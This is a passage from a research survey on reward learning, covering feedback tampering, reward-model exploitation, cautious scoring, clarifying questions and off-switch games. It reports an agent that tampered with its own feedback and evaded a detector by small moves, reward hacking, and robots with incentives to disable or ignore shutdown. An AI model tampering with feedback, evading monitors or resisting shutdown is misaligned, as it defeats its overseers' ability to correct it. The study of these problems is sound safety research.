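In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a different way to remove the incentive to tamper with feedback. At each step, their system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer.

For example, suppose a learner can either buy dinner, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the rating system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. An ordinary learner gets 10 for tampering and 1 for dinner, so it learns to tamper. If the new system takes each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating, whichever action the question is about. Dinner then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the system learns to buy dinner. In general, inflating the ratings doesn't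 change which action scores best if every action's rating rises by the same amount.

In one experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its own feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximising long-term reward | 78% | 1.0 |
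| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback that the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and optimising one step at a time. Asking about a separate action then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector worked well on an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Relying on detection alone is therefore risky in a system that keeps learning.

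The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings reflected long-term consequences better than most people's could. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering don't raise every rating equally. If an assistant talks a family into liking ready-made lasagne, their approval rises for lasagne but not for other dinners, so the effect doesn't cancel out. The assistant would learn to buy more lasagne, but it wouldn't learn to persuade the family more often unless they had also come to approve of the persuasion.

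## Acting while unsure of the reward

An assistant buying dinner for a family may be unsure which of several reward functions is right. It can choose the option with the highest average reward, mark down options whose value is uncertain, or ask the family. Suppose it can't tell whether they like fish. It thinks a fish dinner is equally likely to be worth 4 points or −2, and it is sure that pasta is worth 0.8.

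### When uncertainty makes no difference

Fish is worth 1 point on average, so an assistant that maximises the average buys fish every evening. An assistant that was certain fish was worth exactly 1 would do the same. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds in general for an agent that has finished learning. The expected total reward of a policy is

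total = Σ (expected visits to state s) × reward(s)

where later visits may count for less. The number of visits depends on the policy and the world, but not on which reward is true. Averaging the total over the possible rewards therefore just replaces reward(s) with its average, which is why the robot that made 90 staples needed only its average estimate.

The result no longer holds if the agent can learn from its actions. Suppose the family's reaction to the first fish dinner shows whether they like fish. Over ten evenings, the assistant expects 1 point from the first dinner and 2.4 from each of the other nine, because it will serve fish if they liked it and pasta if they didn't. The total is 22.6 points, compared with 10 for serving fish every night regardless. Uncertainty can therefore change behaviour only if the agent expects to learn something or its designer has deliberately made it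 cautious.

Averaging over possible rewards can still guard against unlikely but serious harms. If a peanut sauce is 95% likely to be worth 1 point and 5% likely to cause an allergic reaction worth −100, its average reward is about −4, so the assistant doesn't buy it. A system that kept only the most probable reward would. But averaging protects the family only if the system considers the possibility of an allergy and gives it roughly the right probability.

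*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that maximising expected reward may not be enough where safety matters. It proposes seeking a policy that is very likely to come close to the best achievable result. If "very likely" means 90% and "close" means within 1 point, neither fish nor pasta qualifies, since each has an even chance of falling about 3 points short. The assistant would have to gather more evidence to meet this standard.

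A designer who needs only the average reward can estimate it without calculating a posterior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which the rewards are known. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average reward given the behaviour, which is all an agent needs once it has stopped learning. The network is guaranteed to learn this average only if it has plenty of data and people behave as they did in the training examples, so the guarantee would no longer hold if people changed how they express their wishes.

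### Discounting what is uncertain

*Pessimism* means scoring an option below its estimated average, by more when the estimate is less certain. The usual training for language models gives a natural place to add it. The developer maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the penalty for departing from the starting model and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

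Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each answer with a probability distribution p over its reward r. They then imagine an adversary who can swap p for a gloomier distribution q, but has to pay β times the divergence between the two. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

score = minimum over q of [average of r under q + β × KL(q, p)]

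The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this choice gives

score = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β) under p)

If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

score = μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose reply A has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while reply B has a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

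| β | Reply A | Reply B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 − 1.00/1 = 1.00 | 1.7 − 0.04/1 = 1.66 | B |
| 5 | 2.0 − 1.00/10 = 1.90 | 1.7 − 0.04/10 ≈ 1.70 | A |

The choice flips at β = 1.6. A small β lets the model move far from where it started, where the reward model is easier to exploit, so it makes some sense for caution to grow as β shrinks. But Hahami and colleagues use the same β to control both movement and caution only for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the two values could differ. A developer who wants a model that changes a lot but isn't very cautious would need to set them separately.

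The formula connects several rules that developers already use with *ensembles*, groups of reward models that score the same answer. As β grows, the result approaches the ensemble's average score. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. Between these extremes, developers can subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, but this matches the formula exactly only when the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At β = 0.25, subtracting the variance term gives −3.9, which is lower than any model's score, while the exact formula gives −1.6.

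Probability theory alone doesn't require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that another, equally standard derivation produces the same formula with a plus sign, which raises the score of uncertain answers. At β = 0.5, reply A would then score 3.0 and reply B 1.74. The paper explains what each rule assumes, but it contains no experiments to show which works best.

Optimism helps a system that is still learning, because trying an uncertain option provides evidence about it. A pessimistic dinner assistant that avoids fish because it is unsure whether the family likes it will never see their reaction, so it will stay unsure and keep avoiding fish. If the family's tastes drift and the assistant adds uncertainty over time, as a filter does, it may avoid more and more foods that it hasn't served recently. Pessimism seems better suited to choices that could do serious harm than to everyday ones.

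Extreme pessimism can also leave a system with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which the system scores each response by the lowest value that any reward function consistent with the data assigns to it. Every response gets zero from at least one of these functions, so all responses score zero and the system can't pick out a good one. Similarly, an assistant that knows one family member dislikes either fish or meat, but not which, would rate a fish dinner and a meat dinner as equally worthless, although one is fine.

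### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

An ordinary reward model outputs a score but no measure of its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the main ways of adding one. In an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models with different random starting points, then uses the mean of their scores as the estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. Training many full models takes a lot of compute, so developers often train several small networks on top of one shared large language model instead. The main alternative is a Bayesian method that starts with a bell-curve prior over some of the weights, often just those in the final layer, and approximates the posterior with another bell curve.

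*RewardUQ* evaluates these estimates partly by how often a model is confident and wrong. A model counts as confident about a comparison if its ranges for the two answers don't overlap. The size and initialisation of the underlying language model mattered most, and the results suggest most earlier work would have done better starting from a model already tuned to judge answers.

Small ensembles measure variance badly even when nothing else is wrong. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the estimated variance from five models has a typical error of about 71%. A more serious problem is that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. If J models each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

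variance of the average's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement between models = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

For five models with σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The reward models disagree least where their average is least reliable. A pessimistic score that uses their disagreement as its variance would therefore subtract almost nothing from the average where caution matters most. Adding models helps little, since averaging a hundred models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

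No calculation on an ensemble's scores can reveal the error its models share. If every model scores long answers one point too high, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its random errors look like an error that all the other models share. Two judges with independent errors can solve that problem.

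Searching through more answers makes a shared error more harmful, because the search favours answers the models overrate. Under some assumptions about the errors, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2 × v × ln K) on average, where v is the error variance of the ensemble's average and K is the number of answers. With 512 answers, this limit is about 1.6 points for the uncorrelated models in the table and 3.4 for those with a correlation of 0.9.

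Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in their final training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judgements of several evaluator models. Its scores were smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training they kept rising while its accuracy fell. Reward models with unbiased, independent errors are hard to find, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with them, the loss from using an ensemble shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its size.

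Sometimes a developer knows the direction of a shared error. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study reward models that score each step of a solution by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. These models often learn from a strong language model's attempts, so they overestimate a weaker model's chances. Their method first gives more weight to the ensemble members predicted to be reliable on the problem at hand. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), just as the adversary does. They report more accurate scores on several reasoning benchmarks. However, a weighted average can't fall below the lowest member's score, so if every member's score is far too high, part of the error will remain.

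### Caution when choosing among many answers

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Larger values of N help at first, but eventually the winner is often an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this problem by penalising unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The prediction is good for familiar answers and poor for strange ones, so its error can serve as a measure of uncertainty:

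cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of problems, training the small network only on the school mathematics set, GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
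|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model worked best and lost little accuracy as N grew. On the two harder sets, the penalty alone worked best. Choosing the most ordinary-looking answer there beat choosing the one the reward model scored highest, which shows how misleading the reward model had become.

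The penalty may work partly by enforcing a format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. This is useful for problems with a standard solution, but an unusual answer that is better than the typical ones would lose points too. A more accurate prediction network gave worse results, apparently because it predicted strange answers too well to distinguish them from typical ones.

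How well best-of-N performs also depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that earlier theory judged methods by their expected true reward, while reward models learn from comparisons. They instead analyse how often the chosen answer would win a comparison. By that measure, several earlier remedies are provably suboptimal, and a simple variant of best-of-N avoids exploiting the reward model while still performing optimally.

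### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also make mistakes when they write a reward function themselves, usually because they didn't think of some situation. A family might tell its assistant to spend as little as possible on food, with ordinary weekday dinners in mind. The family probably doesn't want the assistant to follow that instruction literally for a wedding anniversary.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

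P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true reward earned in those situations by following the written reward)

The constant k expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward. Two candidates for the true reward that differ only in situations the designer never considered explain the written reward equally well, so the system stays as unsure between them as it was before seeing the written reward.

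In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The real world contains lava but the training map doesn't, so the designer never mentions it. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the robot can infer that it doesn't know how bad lava is.

A robot that maximises average reward ignores how unsure it is about that reward. Suppose a route across lava saves 2 points, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth 10, 0 or −10. The lava's average value is zero, so the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample many possible rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is a net loss of 8 points, so the robot goes around.

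In simulations, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of the ground. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because its inference problem was harder: it had to find a reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain that reward was. The cautious robot also coped with two sensors that always agreed in training but sometimes disagreed later, by heading for a target that both recognised.

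The worst-case rule has two drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The rule also needs a reference point. If the designer sets the value of staying put to zero under every possible reward, the robot moves only if moving is better under all of them. Setting a different action to zero can change the robot's decision, even though the designer wants the same thing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, comparing each route with typical behaviour on the training map worked best, but they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

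They also expect follow-up questions to the designer to matter most for using the posterior well. For example, the robot could avoid many detours by asking one question about lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines the two approaches in a system that plans cautiously and chooses what to ask about.

### Choosing what to ask

The standard way to choose a question is to pick the one with the highest expected *information gain*, which is the average reduction in the system's uncertainty:

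gain = H(reward) − average over answers of H(reward | answer)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 for certainty. An assistant might give even odds to two rewards, "quick" and "home-cooked", which differ by one point per dinner. If it asks the family to choose between one ready-made dinner and one home-cooked one, the noisy-choice model with T = 1 predicts that they will pick the option their true reward favors 73% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. If the choice is between four ready-made dinners and four home-cooked ones, the difference is four points, they pick the favored option 98% of the time, and the expected gain rises to 0.87 bits. Asking which of two ready-made lasagnes they prefer gains no information if each reward gives both the same score.

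The system calculates this gain from its own posterior, so it underestimates the value of a question about something it is wrongly sure of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robot arms that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but give little attention to how close the cup gets to people. An ordinary learner would conclude that closeness to people hardly matters, and would waste its first questions correcting that belief.

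The method uses patterns in the demonstrations to identify which features the person neglected, and a language model to identify which are irrelevant. Before asking any questions, the robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, have a weight near zero. It then chooses questions using the information gain formula, which steers them towards the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those.

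In simulations, the edited beliefs improved on standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and each made the other more effective. However, the explanations can lead to wrong inferences, because the robot interprets the answer as if the person considered only the features the robot named. If the robot named only the distance from people, and someone picks a path because it avoids the laptop, the robot will wrongly attribute that choice to the distance from people.

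Choosing questions by uncertainty fails if the uncertainty estimate is poor. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble chose comparisons for training a language reward model and did no better than random selection. A question can also yield information that is irrelevant to any decision the system will make. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses different rules for choosing questions, depending on whether the aim is to learn the reward or to act well.

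Questions also take people's time. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that packs objects from a conveyor belt. The robot can ask a person where an object should go, ask them to teach it a skill, or hand over the task. Before asking about a preference, it plans the remaining tasks for each possible answer. It asks only if the cost of the question plus the average cost of those plans is no higher than the cost of continuing without an answer.

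A robot deciding whether to ask a question should consider future tasks, because one answer can help with many of them. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that a mug goes on the top shelf, and it loses 10 points for misplacing a mug and 5 for asking a question. For one mug, guessing loses 3 points on average, so the robot should guess. For five mugs, with no other feedback, guessing loses 15 points on average, so the robot should ask. In simulations, the method reduced the total penalty by 12–20% compared with the best alternative, and on a physical robot by 23%. The method assumes that one answer settles a preference. If preferences drift, an answer helps with fewer future tasks and the robot has to ask again.

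### Planning around an unknown goal

A system can also learn by watching and waiting, without asking questions. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained sees the player's actions but not the plan of the house, and it can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block that is 40% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average. Because of this expected loss, the assistant holds back until the player's actions reveal more, even without a penalty for uncertainty.

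A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing in this task because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even with several adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the player will do next. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

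The assistant also needed a realistic model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models. The models that only maximised reward, including one close to the noisy-choice model, predicted real actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The researchers chose a model that combines planning with imitation of the recorded players.

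With this simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and saved the player around 65 of 245 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert saved about four. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

These results are good evidence that a system can plan with a huge number of possible goals, which many researchers had considered impractical. They are weaker evidence that this approach beats the usual training for chat assistants, because the comparison included only the imitation stage of that training, not the later stage that uses people's ratings. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant began with a good idea of what people might build. The goal never changed during a session, so it is unclear how the assistant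 would respond if a player decided halfway through to build something else.

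## When uncertainty makes a system accept correction

A robot that is unsure where a mug goes asks because the answer may change what it does. Similarly, a system that is unsure whether its plan is good can gain from letting a person stop it. Designers hope this incentive will make a system *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction, changes of goal and shutdown. Most formal results concern a narrower behaviour, *deference*, which means waiting for a person's decision and abiding by it when the system could act alone.

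### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a single decision. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off. This is worth 0.
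3. It can tell the person about the plan and wait. The person then either allows the plan, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing from staying on as such.

Suppose the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof compares the options case by case. If U is positive, the person allows the plan, so waiting earns as much as acting. If U is negative, the person stops the plan, so waiting earns as much as switching off. Waiting therefore matches the better option in both cases, although the robot doesn't know which case it is in. In symbols,

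gain from waiting = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

For the assistant that thinks a fish dinner is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, acting is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2, because the family will refuse the fish if they dislike it.

The argument holds only if the person's decision depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random half the time, waiting would earn half of U on average, which is never more than the better of its other two options. The robot must also be uncertain about U. If it knows U, it gains nothing by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and it loses by waiting for one who might decide wrongly.

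### How much uncertainty is enough

The gain has a simple formula when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Let φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π), the height of the standard bell curve at x, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a draw from that curve falls below x. Writing U as m + sZ, where Z is such a draw, the plan is good when Z is above −m/s. Adding up the value over those cases gives

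average of max(U, 0) = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

If m is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth m. Subtracting m leaves s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s). If m is negative, the best alternative is worth 0 and nothing needs subtracting. One formula covers both cases:

gain from waiting = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

The table applies it to a dinner with an estimated value of 0.5, when asking the family costs 0.001.

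| Standard deviation s | Chance that the dinner is a mistake | Gain from waiting | Does the assistant ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.198 | Yes |
| 0.31 | 5% | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.000000005 | No |

The middle row shows the lowest uncertainty the filter reaches when it models the family's tastes as drifting. The last row shows the uncertainty of a learner that assumes a fixed reward, after 100 ratings. If its estimate stays at 0.5, that learner stops asking after 20 ratings, while the filter keeps asking for as long as it runs.

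In this game, a system keeps enough uncertainty if the gain from asking exceeds the cost. For the dinner in the table, s has to be at least about 0.22. The right level varies because the gain also depends on m. For a dinner with an estimated value of 1, the assistant with s = 0.31 would gain only about 0.00005 from asking, so it would buy the dinner without asking.

The gain from asking also depends on what the assistant is uncertain about. Suppose it thinks a dinner is 99.9% likely to be worth 0.6 and 0.1% likely to cause an allergic reaction worth −100. The average is again about 0.5, but the gain from asking is 0.1, which is 100 times the value lost by asking. To get the assistant to ask about dangerous dinners, a designer would do better to make sure it considers the danger than to make it less certain about every dinner.

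An assistant that is too uncertain asks needless questions. Suppose the evidence justifies s = 0.1, but the designer sets s to 0.31 to keep the assistant deferential. Over 1,000 dinners, the family would almost certainly never refuse one, and they would lose 1 point in total to the questions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another drawback of uncertainty by simulating a robot that first gets a noisy signal of what the person wants. The robot and person together got the most reward when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. A robot that was too uncertain after seeing the signal had a stronger incentive to defer but got less reward, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant unsure which of fifty recipes someone would like can still ask permission, but it has little basis for choosing one to suggest. Uncertainty that reflects real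 drift therefore seems easier to justify than uncertainty added only to make the system defer.

### People who give wrong answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler, riding alone, to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure it should keep driving and a toddler is a poor judge of whether something is wrong.

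Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever the shape of its belief and whatever kind of mistakes the person makes. They are the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each of those two cases. If the robot would otherwise act, it should wait when

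P(bad) × average harm × P(person stops a bad plan) > P(good) × average benefit × P(person stops a good plan)

Suppose a car has a 99% chance of being right to drive on, which has a value of 10, and a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, which has a value of −100. An adult who can press a switch to stop the car, and is right 99% of the time, prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 100 × 0.99 = 0.99 and causes an average loss of 0.99 × 10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10, so the car should defer to the adult. A toddler who presses the switch at random half the time prevents an average loss of 0.50 but causes an average loss of 4.95, so the car should not defer to the toddler.

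Smaller errors can remove the incentive as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the noisy-choice model to the person's decision and derive

gain from waiting = s² × (average slope of the person's response) − |m| × P(person overrules the robot)

The slope is how fast the chance of permission rises with the plan's value. With T = 0.25, a family refuses a dinner worth 0.5 about 12% of the time. If the assistant estimates a dinner's value at 0.5, it gains about 0.17 by waiting for permission when s = 1, but loses about 0.04 when s = 0.31, even with no penalty for asking. The uncertainty that drift maintains made waiting worthwhile with a family that never errs, but is too small to do so with this family.

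Whether a robot accepts correction depends on how often it believes people err. If it overestimates their error rate, it will ignore good corrections, and as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, it can't learn the right rate from behaviour without further assumptions. Telling the robot that people never err doesn't solve the problem, because if a person then approves a plan with a hidden harm, the robot will conclude that they want the harm (Freedman and Gleave, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, 2022).

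*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves similar results for a robot that learns a person's reward from their stated preferences. If the person is rational, the robot always remains under their supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot remains under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the reward. A reward model that outputs a single score for each answer doesn't meet this condition, and meeting the condition doesn't guarantee deference.

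Benavoli and colleagues also point out that people can look less reliable than they are. Someone who can't rank two options, such as a safer job and a more meaningful one, may pick differently each time they have to choose. The robot treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer to them. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem.

A robot may also have sources of information other than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A household assistant with access to the family's messages might learn more from them than from answers that are wrong 12% of the time.

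### Longer interactions and costly questions

The off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down loses no future reward. Freedman and Gleave extend it to many rounds. Suppose an assistant with 100 evenings ahead of it proposes fish for dinner, and the family tells it to switch off. The assistant has learned that fish has negative value to them, but nothing about pasta. It can therefore expect more reward from staying on, doing nothing tonight and suggesting pasta tomorrow.

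Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the plan but leaves the robot on. A rational person then says "off" only if no other plan is worth proposing, so the robot has no reason to stay on. The fix depends on people using "wait" and "off" this way. If the robot thinks a family might say "off" out of annoyance, it again has a reason to ignore the instruction.

Long plans are also harder to judge than single actions, so people are likely to misjudge them more often. If a robot asks about one small step at a time instead, the number of questions grows with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before each action, such as picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. A commenter on their post adds that small steps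 aren't always easy to judge, since nobody could approve the individual bits a computer sends over the internet.

When asking a question reduces the reward, the best robot sometimes acts on an uncertain plan without asking. If each question reduces the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.001, the assistant with s = 0.31 stops asking about the dinner worth 0.5. Freedman and Gleave argue that such a robot may still be safe enough, because it shuts down when told to. They also observe that the robots in their examples mostly fail by pausing or seeking more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that a person has just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring about the cases they examined, but they leave defining "sufficiently corrigible" to future work.

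In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) treat when to ask as something both sides can learn. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and the person simultaneously decides whether to trust it or oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the AI asks. They prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards and the burden of asking, any extra autonomy that benefits the AI can't make the person worse off. They treat these conditions as a specification that the designer has to meet by setting the penalties.

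The first test of the idea used a grid with patches of lava. The AI's fixed route crossed the lava. An overseer, who didn't know the destination, could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Through trial and error, the AI learned to ask the overseer when it was near the lava, and the overseer learned to step in at those points. The pair reached the goal without entering the lava.

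In a second test, two language models with 30 billion parameters played the AI and the person in tasks with vague instructions, such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations, and the AI's questions came mostly at risky points. But both models were trained together, with rewards that penalised violations. A real supervisor doesn't retrain alongside the AI, and a designer can penalise only the violations that somebody has thought to define.

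### A mistake in the reward function

The theorem also assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers whatever it might have wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it doesn't. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

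The faulty system is as unsure about θ as the working one, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person could reveal about θ would change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the system whatever orders they gave. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it.

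Carey then considers a system with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told. The person can order the safe action and, if the system takes the risky path, tell it to shut down. This strategy earns 1 point when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the rule protects the person only where they can give the shutdown instruction. If another route to the same reward bypasses that point, the faulty system takes it.

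Two attempts to remove this incentive also fail in Carey's examples. If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the designer gives the system the same reward it would have earned by continuing, much like the balancing reward in Holtman's car factory, its behavior depends on trivial details. The system accepts shutdown if avoiding the instruction would bring slightly less reward, and avoids the instruction if that would bring slightly more, for instance because it can reuse the button's parts.

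The examples are artificial, but the problem they illustrate is general. People need an off switch most when the rest of the system has gone wrong, which is when the theorem's assumptions are least likely to hold. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior or the reward function contains large errors. The system would also need an incentive to keep the module, and how to provide one is still unsolved.

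Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task can compensate for evading one. Ordinary rewards can't express this priority because a large enough gain always outweighs a fixed penalty. Their design ranks outcomes first by whether the system respected the instruction and only then by how well it did the task. The system defers because of this ranking, and its uncertainty about the task doesn't affect whether it shuts down.

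### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational person, shared payoffs and no penalty for asking. It finds that the best joint strategy can still require the robot to act without asking.

In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is the legacy kind, written for version 1.0, or the modern kind, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

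| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because it would be worth 2 on average. The pair then earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average.

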